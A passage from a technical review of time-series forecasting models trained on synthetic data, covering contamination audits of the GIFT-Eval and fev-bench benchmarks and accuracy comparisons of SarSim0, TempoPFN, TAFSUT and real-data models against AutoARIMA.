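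In the second experiment, Meyer and colleagues tested whether the effect persists in a more mixed corpus. They trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had both forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. One version's stock data ended in December 2019, before the Covid crash, while the other's continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had a mean absolute error of 190, compared with 217 for the other. It did better in eight of ten pairs of runs, and a 95% interval for the average difference is about 4 to 50 points. After 1 May, the two were equally accurate.

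The experiment has two weaknesses. One of the seven indices, the Dow Jones, overlaps almost directly with the S&P 500 because they share many companies. The stock data also began only in 2015 or later, so the training data that stopped in 2019 contained no crash as large as the one in 2020. The version trained on later data may simply have learned what a crash looks like, which would be a legitimate skill. A third version trained on the 2008 crash could separate this skill from knowledge about 2020. The size of the effect for forecasters trained on millions of series remains unknown.

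### Which benchmark series the real-data models trained on

Oreshkin and colleagues compared SarSim0 with models trained on real data, and for four of those models they marked which of 22 datasets from GIFT-Eval and the M-Series had been used in training. GIFT-Eval's score is computed over configurations rather than datasets, so the table also shows how many configurations the marked datasets cover.

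| | Datasets, of 22 | GIFT-Eval configurations, of 97 | M-Series datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 4 | 26 | M4 |
| TTM-R2 | 10 | 40 | none |
| Moirai | 16 | 48 | all four |
| TimesFM | 3 | 21 | M4 |

The paper says that Moirai trained on 76% of the evaluation datasets, but 16 of 22 is 73% (16 of 21 would be 76%). The overlap covers about half of the configurations, because several datasets that Moirai did not use, such as the electricity transformers, appear in GIFT-Eval many times. On the M-Series, one overlapping dataset is enough to compromise a score. If M4 has about 95% of the weight, as its number of series implies, the M-Series results of Chronos and TimesFM come almost entirely from a dataset they trained on.

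The audit is inconsistent about TimesFM's training data. Its text first lists M4, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, then only M4 and Weather, while its table marks M4, Weather and Electricity. Electricity accounts for eight GIFT-Eval configurations, so without it TimesFM's total would fall from 21 to 13. Meyer and colleagues separately concluded that TimesFM appears to have trained on hourly traffic data, which fits the four-dataset list better. Until someone settles the question, it is safer to treat TimesFM's Electricity results as contaminated. A smaller inconsistency is that the text lists the Hospital dataset for TTM-R2 and the table does not.

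The audit doesn't distinguish between training on a dataset's test values and training only on its earlier history. Moirai's training archive, for example, contained the training portions of the M-Series datasets. A mark therefore means that the test was not strictly zero-shot, but the model may not have been trained on the test values.

Overlap helps a model more often than it hurts, so it strengthens the result when a synthetic-only model beats a model with overlap. When the synthetic-only model loses, the other model's overlap may explain part of the gap. According to the audit, none of the four models trained on the BizITObs, Bitbrains, Restaurant, ETT or M_DENSE datasets, which together supply 41 of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations. Anyone with each model's error on every configuration could make a fairer comparison by averaging over those 41 alone.

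### Overlap within the benchmarks

Training and test data can also overlap within a benchmark. Many of GIFT-Eval's configurations share a dataset, but each has its own training split. Si Salem and colleagues checked whether the training split of one configuration contains test values of another. The 97 configurations form 9,409 ordered pairs, and 521 of these pairs share an underlying dataset.

They found 38 exact conflicts, in which the same values at the same frequency appear in one configuration's training split and another's test set. This can happen because configurations hold out stretches of different lengths. If one holds out the last week of a dataset and another the last two months, most of those two months are in the first configuration's training split.

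Another 98 pairs may also overlap, because the training split and the test set cover the same series over the same period at different frequencies. Si Salem and colleagues did not compare the values in most of these pairs, but they confirmed one case. Adding up every six consecutive 10-minute values from a solar training split reproduces 174,264 hourly test values almost perfectly. These values come from 137 series and cover about 53 days per series.

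Together, the conflicts and candidates involve 13.1 million different test values, at least 32% of those in GIFT-Eval. Electricity use and Seattle traffic account for three quarters of the 13.1 million. Anyone who trains one model on all the training splits together risks including these values, even if each split is safe for its own configuration. The counts do not show that any published model was trained on these values, and they do not apply to models that do not use the training splits.

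For fev-bench, the same audit found no exact conflicts and 48 candidate conflicts between frequencies, involving 1.6 million test values. The lack of exact conflicts probably reflects the benchmark's policy of not reusing a dataset at several horizons. This result is not directly comparable with the 38 exact conflicts in GIFT-Eval, because the audit used the official training splits for GIFT-Eval and the history available before each task's first forecast for fev-bench.

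Neither audit searched exhaustively for partial or altered copies under different names, though such copies exist. For example, while preparing real training data, Si Salem and colleagues found that a monthly tourism dataset shares some history with M4's monthly series. The shared stretches they checked did not include any test values.

### What the benchmarks count as overlap

Aksu and colleagues released GIFT-Eval with a training corpus of about 230 billion data points, selected to avoid the benchmark's test data. Developers can train on other data, so the leaderboard also needs a way to flag overlap. According to its update log, GIFT-Eval added a "TestData Leakage" column on 5 August 2025, marked yes or no for each model.

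In a yes-or-no column, a model that trained on one small test dataset has the same entry as one that trained on sixteen. A model can also get the leaderboard's "zero-shot" tag after training on series that correlate with the test data and cover the same period, such as a neighbouring city's traffic, because those series are in neither the test data nor the training split.

fev-bench's protocol works task by task. As Si Salem and colleagues describe it, a model overlaps with a task if it trained on any part of the same dataset at the same frequency, even if the training data stopped before the test period. The protocol replaces the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt. This removes the benefit of memorisation, but it also raises the score of any model that would have done worse than Chronos-Bolt without the overlap, and lowers the score of any that would have done better.

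The protocol allows training on the same dataset at a different frequency. For example, Si Salem and colleagues removed data on Alabama's solar plants from the corpus they used for GIFT-Eval, but kept the sub-daily versions in the corpus for fev-bench, which tests on daily and weekly solar data.

Researchers disagree about whether this exception is reasonable. One argument for it is that hourly data look very different from daily totals for the same months, so a network may not recognise one from the other. Meyer and colleagues argue that the two remain highly correlated once their timestamps are aligned, and that a good forecaster should recognise the same trends at any resolution. The solar sums show that data at one frequency contain information about the other. It is less clear whether networks use this information, since the Madrid and S&P 500 experiments each used only one frequency.

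### Does simulation guarantee a clean test?

Oreshkin and colleagues say that simulated data is guaranteed to be free of leakage. This is true for the forms of overlap above, because a program that reads no real data cannot pass on copies, resampled versions or training splits of it. The simulated series also have no real dates, so a network cannot use them to learn when a particular crash or cold spell happened.

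The guarantee depends on the program reading no real data, and a simulator could use real data without copying it. For example, a designer might estimate the typical growth of a benchmark's sales series from their full length, including a test year in which growth jumped from 2% to 10%, and centre the simulator's trends on that estimate. Every simulated series would be new, but the prior would be shifted towards the test year's growth.

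Filtering simulated series by their resemblance to real ones can also pass information about the benchmark into the training data. Picking the closest of 1,000 candidates passes on up to 10 bits, so a training set of 100,000 series picked this way could contain up to a million bits about the benchmark, far more than a designer passes on by choosing between a few simulator settings.

ForecastPFN's generator, KernelSynth and SarSim0 neither fit nor filter in this way. Their designers set the distributions by hand. Oreshkin and colleagues describe TimePFN, a 2025 method for several related series, as combining Gaussian-process kernels and mixing the resulting channels, and their description includes no fitting to real data. Designers can still bring knowledge of real data into a simulator. For example, they may add sudden drops because they know that many series collapsed in early 2020. But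 drops at random times don't show a network when the next one will come, so they give it much less information than training on the stock indices of 2020 would.

A model pretrained only on simulated data can still be exposed to benchmark data if it is fine-tuned afterward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models*, pretrained a network called SymTime only on artificial series computed from random mathematical formulas. They then fine-tuned it for each task before measuring its accuracy, so its results are not zero-shot. Much of its accuracy comes from the fine-tuning. On ETTm1, a dataset of electricity transformer measurements, the network's mean squared error was 0.401 without pretraining and 0.376 after pretraining on a billion simulated values. On the related ETTh2, the same pretraining raised the error from 0.376 to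 0.403.

The name TAFSUT covers both kinds of model. The original version was trained only on simulated series. Si Salem and colleagues then trained it further on real data in two separate runs, one for each benchmark. They trained the fev-bench version on M4, COVID deaths and electricity use, which are in GIFT-Eval, and the GIFT-Eval version on M5 sales and Texas electricity data, which are in fev-bench. Each adapted version is therefore suitable only for the benchmark it was made for, and only the original version's results are evidence about training on simulated data alone.

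### Fresh data and future data

A benchmark can avoid known overlap by using datasets that earlier benchmarks rarely or never included. *It's TIME* does this with 50 datasets and 98 tasks from government websites, research and industry partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. It also excludes series that a statistical test could not distinguish from white noise and variables with no clear pattern. This makes the tasks more meaningful, but the results apply to series that people had already judged forecastable.

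The paper's claim that its evaluation is free from data leakage is too strong. Some of the data were publicly available, so a company could have collected them for a private training corpus. More importantly, even if a dataset is new to benchmarks, a model trained on other series from the same period may have an advantage, for example if the test period is 2022 and the model was trained on other series from 2022.

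Only test data from after training rule out both problems. Meyer and colleagues propose that if the latest training observation of any model in a comparison is from time $t$, every test value should come from $t+1$ or later. Developers could then train on any data, and nobody would have to audit it. The M6 competition already worked this way, since its participants forecast the future prices of financial assets. TempusBench provides 48 tasks from sources outside any known training corpus and proposes live evaluation, and Fidel-TS collects its data through restricted live interfaces.

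Testing models only on data recorded after their training data end limits what a benchmark can cover. Hourly series produce hundreds of test values in a month, but a six-year forecast of yearly data takes six years to check. Each new model with more recent training data also moves the start of the test period forward. The organisers then have to run the older models again on the new period to keep the comparison fair, because one month may be harder to forecast than another.

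Future data would also show how much overlap has affected comparisons between real-data and synthetic-only models. Researchers could compare the errors of one frozen model of each kind on an existing benchmark, then on new values from the same sources. The synthetic-only model was trained on no real series, so its errors would show whether the new period is harder to forecast. If the real-data model's lead shrank on the new values, overlap would be a likely reason.

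## Accuracy against models trained on real data and against statistical methods

The comparison between simulated and real training data rests on existing datasets, mostly public benchmarks, because there has been no test on future data. In 2024, models trained only on simulated data did worse than models trained on real data. By January 2026 they were beating the 2024 generation of real-data models, but newer real-data models had also improved by then. Several of the strongest forecasters of late 2026 train on both kinds of data.

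### ForecastPFN's tests

Dooley and colleagues tested ForecastPFN on seven real datasets in 2023. They were interested in series with very little history, sometimes 40 observations or fewer. ForecastPFN typically received about the last 30 values of a series, while the competing methods could also train on 300 earlier values of the same series. ForecastPFN was still more accurate, and it took 0.2 seconds on a new dataset, less than a hundredth of the time needed by the transformers that had to train first.

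The model was small by later standards, with one attention layer and two feed-forward layers. It trained on 300,000 simulated series of 200 values. Cutting each series at 101 positions gave about 30 million forecasting tasks. Training used each task about 20 times, for 614 million examples in total, and took 30 hours on one GPU.

Dooley and colleagues finished developing the model before they evaluated it on the seven datasets. They trained it once and used that network throughout, so picking the best of many attempts cannot explain the result.

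But a network that has to learn everything from 300 values is easy to beat. In daily data, 300 values cover less than a year, so the network never sees a yearly cycle repeat. The experiment shows that a reasonable prior helps more than a few hundred observations, but not that the prior is good enough for general use. Later results suggest that it wasn't. When Oreshkin and colleagues trained larger networks on data from the same generator, every one had a higher error on GIFT-Eval than Seasonal Naive.

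### The negative results of 2024

According to Oreshkin and colleagues' summary, two papers from 2024 suggested that training on simulated data alone was unpromising. The Chronos team found that adding KernelSynth series to real data improved accuracy, but that training only on synthetic series could make it much worse. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and colleagues concluded in *Towards Foundation Time Series Model* that pretraining on synthetic data could not compete with even a small amount of real data.

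The SarSim0 experiments support the Chronos finding for KernelSynth. Chronos-Small, which trained mostly on real series, has a GIFT-Eval MASE of 0.892. A similar T5 network trained only on KernelSynth has a MASE of 0.987, about 11% higher. The CRPS gap is smaller, with 0.688 for the KernelSynth network and 0.662 for Chronos-Small.

Training the same T5 network on SarSim0 instead lowers MASE to 0.878 and CRPS to 0.608, both better than Chronos-Small. The negative result therefore seems to come from one simulator, whose series lack short-memory dynamics, counts and bursts, rather than from simulation in general. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The newer networks predict quantiles instead of tokens, which may explain part of their advantage in CRPS, but Chronos-Small should have benefited from the overlap between its training data and the benchmark.

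### TabPFN-TS, TempoPFN and Chronos-2 Synth

The first strong GIFT-Eval results without real training data came from a network that had not trained on time series at all. TabPFN-TS (2025), by Hoo, Müller and colleagues, uses TabPFN-v2, a prior-data fitted network trained on synthetic tables. To forecast a series, it turns time steps into rows of a table, with columns for features of the date. For daily sales, a simple version might look like this:

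| Day number | Day of the week | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | 40 |
| 2 | Tuesday | 35 |
| … | … | … |
| 8 | Monday | ? |

The network fills in the missing entry as it would in any other table. It gets information about the order of the observations only from the columns, and forecasting becomes a regression on the date. This approach works, which suggests that much of forecasting accuracy comes from combining a trend with calendar effects. A model can learn to do that without a realistic simulator of time series.

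*TempoPFN* describes TabPFN-TS as strong on GIFT-Eval but criticises the lack of a public release of its synthetic training data, which makes the result hard to reproduce or build on. The paper also notes that no leading results on that benchmark had been reported for earlier synthetic-only forecasters, such as ForecastPFN and Mamba4Cast.

TempoPFN was tested on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and Chronos-ZS, the Chronos project's collection for zero-shot tests. According to the paper, on these benchmarks it beats the vast majority, but not all, of the models trained on real data. The fully trained model has a GIFT-Eval CRPS of 0.533. In the SarSim0 paper's results, MOIRAI-Large scores 0.599 and Chronos-Base 0.647, so TempoPFN's error is 11% and 18% lower, respectively, if both papers divide by the same Seasonal Naive scores.

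The third model is Chronos-2 Synth, a version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic series. It is a useful reference point because its developers also released the standard Chronos-2, a leading real-data model. Si Salem and colleagues compared Chronos-2 Synth with TAFSUT, and the results appear below.

### SarSim0's main comparison

Oreshkin and colleagues compared their networks with four families of models pretrained on real data, with networks trained separately on each benchmark dataset, and with AutoARIMA. The table leaves out their results for other simulators.

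| | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS | M-Series MASE | M-Series CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained only on SarSim0* | | | | |
| PatchTST | 0.837 | 0.573 | 0.877 | 0.097 |
| N-BEATS | 0.849 | 0.602 | 0.869 | 0.096 |
| *Pretrained on real data* | | | | |
| Chronos-Base | 0.870 | 0.647 | 0.878 | 0.103 |
| MOIRAI-Large | 0.874 | 0.599 | 1.027 | 0.128 |
| Chronos-Small | 0.892 | 0.662 | 0.882 | 0.103 |
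| MOIRAI-Small | 0.946 | 0.650 | 1.089 | 0.124 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.020 | 0.873 | 1.118 | 0.155 |
| TimesFM | 1.077 | 0.680 | 0.930 | 0.098 |
| *Trained on each dataset* | | | | |
| PatchTST | 0.848 | 0.587 | 1.613 | 0.090 |
| N-BEATS | 0.937 | 0.815 | 1.134 | 0.095 |
| *Fitted to each series* | | | | |
| AutoARIMA | 1.074 | 0.912 | 0.843 | 0.096 |

On GIFT-Eval, PatchTST trained on simulations has the lowest error on both measures, with a MASE 4% below those of Chronos-Base and MOIRAI-Large. It completed the benchmarks in 47 minutes, compared with 35 hours for Chronos-Base and 66 hours for MOIRAI-Large.

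The comparison with networks trained on each dataset is more surprising, because those networks had data from the series they were forecasting. N-BEATS trained on simulations beats the same model trained on the real data by 9% on MASE. For PatchTST, the gap is only 1.3%, small enough that another training run might reverse it. Even a tie would be a good result for a network that had never seen a real series.

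The M-Series results are closer. AutoARIMA has the lowest MASE, 0.843 against 0.869 for the better simulation-trained network, and the two tie on CRPS. PatchTST trained on each dataset has the lowest CRPS but the highest MASE, 1.613. That MASE may come from a different formula or a mistake, because a model's CRPS and the absolute error of its median usually rise and fall together.

PatchTST's lead over MOIRAI-Large comes entirely from the multivariate datasets in GIFT-Eval. On these, PatchTST has a MASE of 0.904 against 1.023 for MOIRAI-Large, even though it forecasts each variable separately. On single-variable datasets, MOIRAI-Large is slightly ahead, with 0.773 against 0.788. Oreshkin and colleagues point out that the models trained on real data had seen many of the single-variable datasets in training and, to their knowledge, none of the multivariate ones. Their own audit contradicts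 the latter claim, because it lists the multivariate Jena weather data as training data for three of the models. But the overlap with training data is certainly larger among the single-variable datasets, where the models trained on real data do best.

A more important limitation is that the comparison uses older models. The Chronos, MOIRAI, TimesFM and TTM papers that Oreshkin and colleagues cite all date from 2024. The table omits Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM 2.5, which had come out by the time the SarSim0 paper appeared in January 2026. The results therefore show that models trained on simulated data had caught up with the real-data models of 2024.

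### Does the student beat its teacher?

Oreshkin and colleagues call AutoARIMA the "teacher" of their networks because SarSim0 generates series from the family of models that AutoARIMA fits. On GIFT-Eval, the "student" networks have a much lower error than AutoARIMA, and the researchers describe this as early evidence of generalisation beyond the simulator's components.

The terms are a little misleading because the networks never saw AutoARIMA's forecasts. They trained on the actual continuations of simulated series, so AutoARIMA's accuracy did not limit theirs. The result is interesting because one might expect AutoARIMA, which fits new parameters to each series, to beat a network with fixed weights that learned from the same family of processes.

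One objection is that SarSim0 contains more than SARIMA processes. Its SARIMA-2 and noise stages produce series that no single SARIMA model can describe. Oreshkin and colleagues therefore trained N-BEATS on pure SARIMA series as a control:

| | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS | M-Series MASE | M-Series CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 1.074 | 0.912 | 0.843 | 0.096 |
| N-BEATS, pure SARIMA series | 0.940 | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.101 |
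| N-BEATS, full SarSim0 | 0.849 | 0.602 | 0.869 | 0.096 |

The paper's running text swaps two of these numbers, 0.940 and 0.912, but this doesn't change its conclusion. On GIFT-Eval, training only on SARIMA simulations gives a MASE 12% lower than AutoARIMA's and accounts for about 60% of the full simulator's advantage. On the M-Series, the network trained only on SARIMA simulations is worse than AutoARIMA on both measures.

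#### How well AutoARIMA ran

The control makes the two sides more comparable, but only if AutoARIMA worked properly. Oreshkin and colleagues say they fitted the StatsForecast library's implementation to each test series. They don't say which season lengths they supplied, how much history they used, or what happened when a fit failed. These details matter for GIFT-Eval, where some series have more than 100,000 values and seasons of up to 360 steps.

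The results by sampling frequency suggest that something went wrong on the higher-frequency series. The table shows MASE relative to Seasonal Naive, along with the season length the benchmark uses for scoring.

| Sampling | Configurations | Season length | AutoARIMA | N-BEATS, full SarSim0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 | 360 | 4.744 | 1.830 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 288 | 1.000 | 0.757 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 144 | 1.001 | 0.996 |
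| 15 minutes | 12 | 96 | 0.978 | 0.842 |
| Hourly | 31 | 24 | 1.060 | 0.818 |
| Daily | 15 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.746 |
| Weekly | 8 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.807 |
| Monthly | 5 | 12 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Quarterly | 1 | 4 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Yearly | 1 | 1 | 0.935 | 0.944 |

On 5-minute and 10-minute data, AutoARIMA's MASE is almost exactly 1, the same as Seasonal Naive's. Such a close match would be unlikely if AutoARIMA were selecting and fitting models successfully. It probably fell back on Seasonal Naive for most of these series, or selected models that are effectively equivalent.

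On 10-second data, AutoARIMA's error is nearly five times that of Seasonal Naive, possibly because of long horizons. If a fitted model includes a constant slope that is wrong by 0.01 per step, the forecast is off by 9 after 900 steps. AutoARIMA's MASE is consistent with this, rising from 0.935 at short horizons to 1.615 at long ones.

These six configurations have a large effect on the overall score. The geometric mean of the scores in the table, weighted by the number of configurations, reproduces the published totals of 1.074 for AutoARIMA and 0.849 for N-BEATS. Without the 10-second data, the same calculation gives 0.974 and 0.807. AutoARIMA then beats Seasonal Naive, but N-BEATS still has a 17% lower error than AutoARIMA.

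Restricting the comparison to daily and slower data removes most of the computational problems. On these 30 configurations, AutoARIMA scores 0.876 and N-BEATS 0.770, a gap of 12%. The gap comes almost entirely from daily and weekly series, possibly because of the season length given to AutoARIMA. The user has to supply this length, and GIFT-Eval sets it to 1, meaning no season, for daily and weekly data. If Oreshkin and colleagues used these values, AutoARIMA could not fit a seasonal term for the weekly cycle in daily data, while N-BEATS could find the cycle in the context.

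On monthly, quarterly and yearly data, where the benchmark's season lengths are sensible and AutoARIMA can fit the series easily, the two methods are practically tied, at 0.788 and 0.779. AutoARIMA leads on the M-Series, which consists mainly of such data.

The pure-SARIMA network has no published scores by frequency, so its score on the 30 slower configurations can only be estimated roughly. Its MASE is 11% higher than the full simulator's on GIFT-Eval overall and 2.5% higher on the M-Series. If the gap on the slower configurations lies in this range, the network would score between 0.79 and 0.85 on them, still below AutoARIMA's 0.876. Its advantage over AutoARIMA would then be between 3% and 10%, and the season lengths might explain all of it.

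#### Reasons a network could win

A network trained on SARIMA series could be expected to forecast better than AutoARIMA, even when AutoARIMA is given the right season lengths. One reason is that AutoARIMA chooses a single model and forecasts as if that model were certainly true, while the network approximates an average over all the models in the prior.

In the earlier example with two models, a selection procedure would choose the persistent model and predict 1.62 with a variance of 1, instead of averaging over both models. If the series come from this prior, selecting one model raises the expected squared error from 1.36 to 1.43. The 80% intervals are too narrow and contain only 73% of outcomes.

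This would explain why the pure-SARIMA network's advantage on GIFT-Eval is larger in CRPS (26%) than in MASE (12%), since CRPS also penalises intervals of the wrong width. The M-Series results are evidence against this explanation. Choosing a model is hardest when series are short, so averaging should help most on the M-Series, where many series have fewer than 100 values. But AutoARIMA's CRPS there is slightly better than the pure-SARIMA network's. The network may be poor at short contexts, which were rare in its training, and this could hide a benefit from averaging.

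The prior is also broader than the set of models AutoARIMA considers. Even the pure SARIMA series have fractional orders of integration, whereas AutoARIMA uses only integer orders. The full simulator adds double seasonality, which probably matters most for the 31 hourly configurations, because a single-season model can model only one of the daily and weekly cycles.

Finally, ARIMA models are usually fitted to predict one step ahead and make longer forecasts by applying the equation repeatedly, whereas the network's training loss covers all 512 future steps. This difference matters at long horizons when no ARIMA model describes the series correctly.

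Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. Running both methods on simulated SARIMA series with known season lengths would measure the benefit of averaging, because nothing would be misspecified. Rerunning AutoARIMA on GIFT-Eval with seven-day seasons for daily data, and a limit on history for the longest series, would show how much of the gap came from how AutoARIMA was run. Either way, the network has an advantage for a practitioner who needs one method for many kinds of series, because it needs neither a season length nor a fallback.

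### TAFSUT and Chronos-2 Synth in late 2026

In November 2026, Si Salem and colleagues compared a version of TAFSUT trained only on synthetic data with Chronos-2 Synth, TempoPFN and TabPFN-TS. TAFSUT had the lowest error on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, for both point and probabilistic forecasts. On fev-bench, TabPFN-TS had higher error than TAFSUT even though its published run used future covariates and TAFSUT used only the past values of each series.

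Chronos-2 Synth is the closest comparison. When both models were given the same 8,000 past values, TAFSUT's MASE was 2.65% lower on GIFT-Eval and 1.53% lower on fev-bench. Selection during development could partly explain these margins. Si Salem and colleagues turned off cross-learning, a feature that lets Chronos-2 share information between series, so the result applies to forecasting each series from its own past.

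Extending TAFSUT's context to 32,000 values lowered its errors further on both benchmarks. Its intermediate checkpoints suggest that long histories are the main source of its advantage. The table shows unnormalised MASE on the development samples at successive stages of training. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the set of scored windows can change from stage to stage.

| Past values available to TAFSUT | GIFT-Eval sample, TAFSUT | GIFT-Eval sample, Chronos-2 Synth | fev-bench sample, TAFSUT | fev-bench sample, Chronos-2 Synth |
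|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.182 | 1.175 | 1.219 | 1.227 |
| 4,000 | 1.093 | 1.088 | 1.123 | 1.128 |
| 8,000 | 1.026 | 1.037 | 1.102 | 1.113 |
| 16,000 | 1.008 | 1.037 | 1.097 | 1.113 |
| 32,000 (final version) | 0.998 | 1.037 | 1.096 | 1.113 |

Chronos-2 Synth received at most 8,000 past values, so its scores stop changing after the third row. On the GIFT-Eval sample, it was slightly more accurate than TAFSUT with 1,000 or 4,000 values. TAFSUT was more accurate with 8,000, and its advantage grew to 3.8% in the final version. On the fev-bench sample, TAFSUT was always more accurate, by at most 1.5%.

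Before TAFSUT had finished training, Chronos-2 Synth forecast series from TAFSUT's own generator slightly better than TAFSUT did, with a MASE of 6.31 against 6.34 for 1,000 past values and 128 future steps. The result still suggests that the two priors have much in common. With 8,000 past values and 1,000 future steps, TAFSUT was 19% better on these series but only about 1% better on the two real samples, so most of what it had learned about its own simulator made no difference on real data.

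### What real data adds

Si Salem and colleagues then continued training TAFSUT on a mixture of real and synthetic series. This took 200 epochs for the GIFT-Eval version and 100 for the fev-bench version, after 3,150 epochs on simulations alone. The resulting scores are:

| After training on real data | Score | Rank among public-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, MASE | 0.669 | 4th of 28 |
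| GIFT-Eval, CRPS | 0.461 | 5th of 28 |
| fev-bench, MASE skill | 36.4% | 8th of 24 |
| fev-bench, quantile-loss skill | 47.8% | 8th of 24 |

Si Salem and colleagues present the synthetic-only version's full-benchmark scores in charts, but their other numbers allow an estimate for fev-bench. The adapted system's MASE is 1.002 before division by Seasonal Naive's MASE. This includes the benefit of a separate covariate adapter, which lowers MASE by 11.2% on 30 tasks with known future covariates and by 1.1% on 12 tasks with only past covariates. The average reduction over all 100 tasks is 3.6%, so the MASE would be about 1.04 without the adapter. The synthetic-only version scored 1.096 on the fev-bench sample.

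| TAFSUT on fev-bench | MASE before normalisation | Approximate skill |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series only | 1.096 | 30% |
| With real data | 1.04 | 34% |
| With real data and covariates | 1.002 | 36% |

By this estimate, training on real data lowered the error by about 5%, somewhat more than the covariates did. The first row comes from a sample of windows and the last row comes from the full benchmark, so the true figure could easily be a percentage point or two higher or lower.

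On GIFT-Eval, the published scores give only an upper limit on how much real-data training improved TAFSUT. The version trained only on synthetic data had a lower CRPS than TempoPFN, which scored 0.533, and the version adapted with real data scored 0.461. Real-data training therefore lowered CRPS by at most about 14%. About one percentage point of the 14% came from a better method of producing the nine quantiles.

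The real series may not account for all of the gain. The adapted versions also trained for longer, and Si Salem and colleagues report no control that trained for the same extra time on simulations alone. MASE on the GIFT-Eval sample fell by 0.6% over the last 50 synthetic epochs, which used longer contexts, so more training on simulations would probably have brought some further improvement. The real corpora also contained series that the benchmarks' overlap rules allow but that may still be related to the test data.

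Real data helped less in a classification test. Si Salem and colleagues froze both versions of the network and, for each of the 128 UCR datasets, trained a simple classifier on each version's internal representations. Mean accuracy was 83.7% for the synthetic-only version and 84.4% for the one adapted for GIFT-Eval.

Adapting the real-data version further to the histories available at test time gave a legitimate gain of only 0.2%. The procedure hid the end of each history, updated part of the network to predict it, and then made the actual forecast. When all the series in a batch stopped at the same date, 20 updates lowered GIFT-Eval MASE from 0.669 to 0.668. When the batches followed the benchmark's stored order, MASE fell to 0.568, an apparent gain of 15%. That order allows leakage, because the history of one window often contains the values that another window in the same batch has to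 forecast, so the network could learn some of the answers.

The value of real data may also depend on the network. In Nagpal and colleagues' experiments with small networks, replacing the synthetic mixture with real series lowered CRPS for Chronos-T5-Mini but raised it for Moirai-Small.

### Distance from the best real-data models

On GIFT-Eval, the adapted TAFSUT is close to the best models with public weights, with a MASE of 0.669. Si Salem and colleagues chart the MASE of all 28 releases on an axis that starts at 0.65, so presumably none scores below that and TAFSUT's MASE is at most 3% above the best. The comparison excludes models available only through an online service.

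On fev-bench, the adapted TAFSUT has a lower MASE than Chronos-2 on 65% of the tasks, but a lower MASE than Google's TimesFM-3 on only 36%. For quantile loss, the shares are 56% and 31%. The adapted version was trained on real data and uses covariates, so these figures overstate how well the synthetic-only version would do.

The rankings also don't show that real data alone is enough. Si Salem and colleagues list Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TimesFM-3, Timestral and TimeH2O as models trained on both synthetic and real series. TimesFM-3, Timestral and TimeH2O are among the eight models that beat the adapted TAFSUT on more than half of the fev-bench tasks, measured by quantile loss. The 2024 finding that adding some synthetic data to real data helps has therefore held up better than the finding that synthetic data alone does badly.

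## Where transfer from simulation is weak

Average scores can hide large differences between types of data. Oreshkin and colleagues also report their GIFT-Eval results by field. The table gives MASE relative to Seasonal Naive for PatchTST trained on SarSim0, PatchTST trained separately on each dataset, and two models pretrained on real data.

| | Configurations | PatchTST, SarSim0 | PatchTST, each dataset | Chronos-Base | MOIRAI-Large |
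|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 6 | 0.844 | 0.907 | 0.783 | 0.845 |
| Energy | 32 | 0.945 | 0.983 | 0.924 | 1.026 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 0.665 | 0.685 | 0.644 | 0.699 |
| Nature | 15 | 0.797 | 0.916 | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Sales | 4 | 0.690 | 0.691 | 0.726 | 0.711 |
| Transport | 15 | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.601 |
| Web and cloud computing | 20 | 0.891 | 0.780 | 1.140 | 1.125 |

Simulated training data works best on sales data. N-BEATS trained on SarSim0 has the lowest error of any method there, 0.688, although the error of PatchTST trained on the sales data itself is less than half a percent higher.

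MOIRAI-Large has a 15% lower error than the simulation-trained PatchTST on transport data, which suggests that transfer is weak there. However, much of this lead may come from overlap between training and test data, because MOIRAI trained on the Seattle traffic and Shenzhen taxi data, which supply 11 of the 15 transport configurations.

The clearest shortfall is in web and cloud computing, where PatchTST's error is 14% higher after training on SarSim0 than after training on real data from that domain. General pretraining on real data does not solve the problem either, since Chronos-Base and MOIRAI-Large both do worse than Seasonal Naive there.

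### Ten-second data

This shortfall comes from six of the 20 web and cloud configurations, which contain measurements taken every ten seconds from business applications and IT services. They are the only ten-second data in the benchmark, and Oreshkin and colleagues also report scores by sampling frequency, so one can calculate the average for the other 14 configurations.

| Web and cloud computing, MASE | Ten-second data (6) | Other data (14) |
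|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, SarSim0 | 1.712 | 0.67 |
| PatchTST, each dataset | 1.063 | 0.68 |
| Chronos-Base | 2.481 | 0.82 |
| MOIRAI-Large | 2.486 | 0.80 |

The simulation-trained network's whole deficit comes from six configurations that contain 44 series and cover about one day. On the other 14 configurations, it performs about as well as the network trained on the data and much better than the two pretrained models.

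On these six configurations, every method in the paper has a higher MASE than Seasonal Naive, which repeats the previous hour. SarSim0 may lack the patterns in such data, but the way its networks handle long horizons could also contribute. Four of the six have horizons of 600 or 900 steps, which the networks forecast at half the sampling rate and then interpolate. This can blur short spikes.

*TempoPFN* reports that its model excels on one of the two ten-second datasets. This suggests that a model trained only on synthetic data can forecast such data if its prior contains sudden events.

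### Several seasons and long horizons

TempoPFN's weakness with several seasonal cycles and long horizons, mentioned earlier for quarter-hourly electricity data, also appears with hourly solar output and M_DENSE, a transport dataset. On hourly M_DENSE data at the long horizon, its CRPS is 0.438, compared with 0.291 for TiRex.

Besides the lack of multi-seasonal generators, a possible cause is that TempoPFN's training series have at most 2,048 values. With quarter-hourly data and a horizon of 720 steps, that leaves 1,328 past values, just under two weeks, so the network can hardly learn how a weekly cycle develops over time.

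SarSim0 has a stage for double seasonality and a longer context, and networks trained on it do comparatively well on such data. PatchTST trained on SarSim0 has a MASE of 0.828 on quarter-hourly series, the lowest in the paper. But that comparison does not include TiRex, and neither paper separates the effect of the generator from that of the context length.

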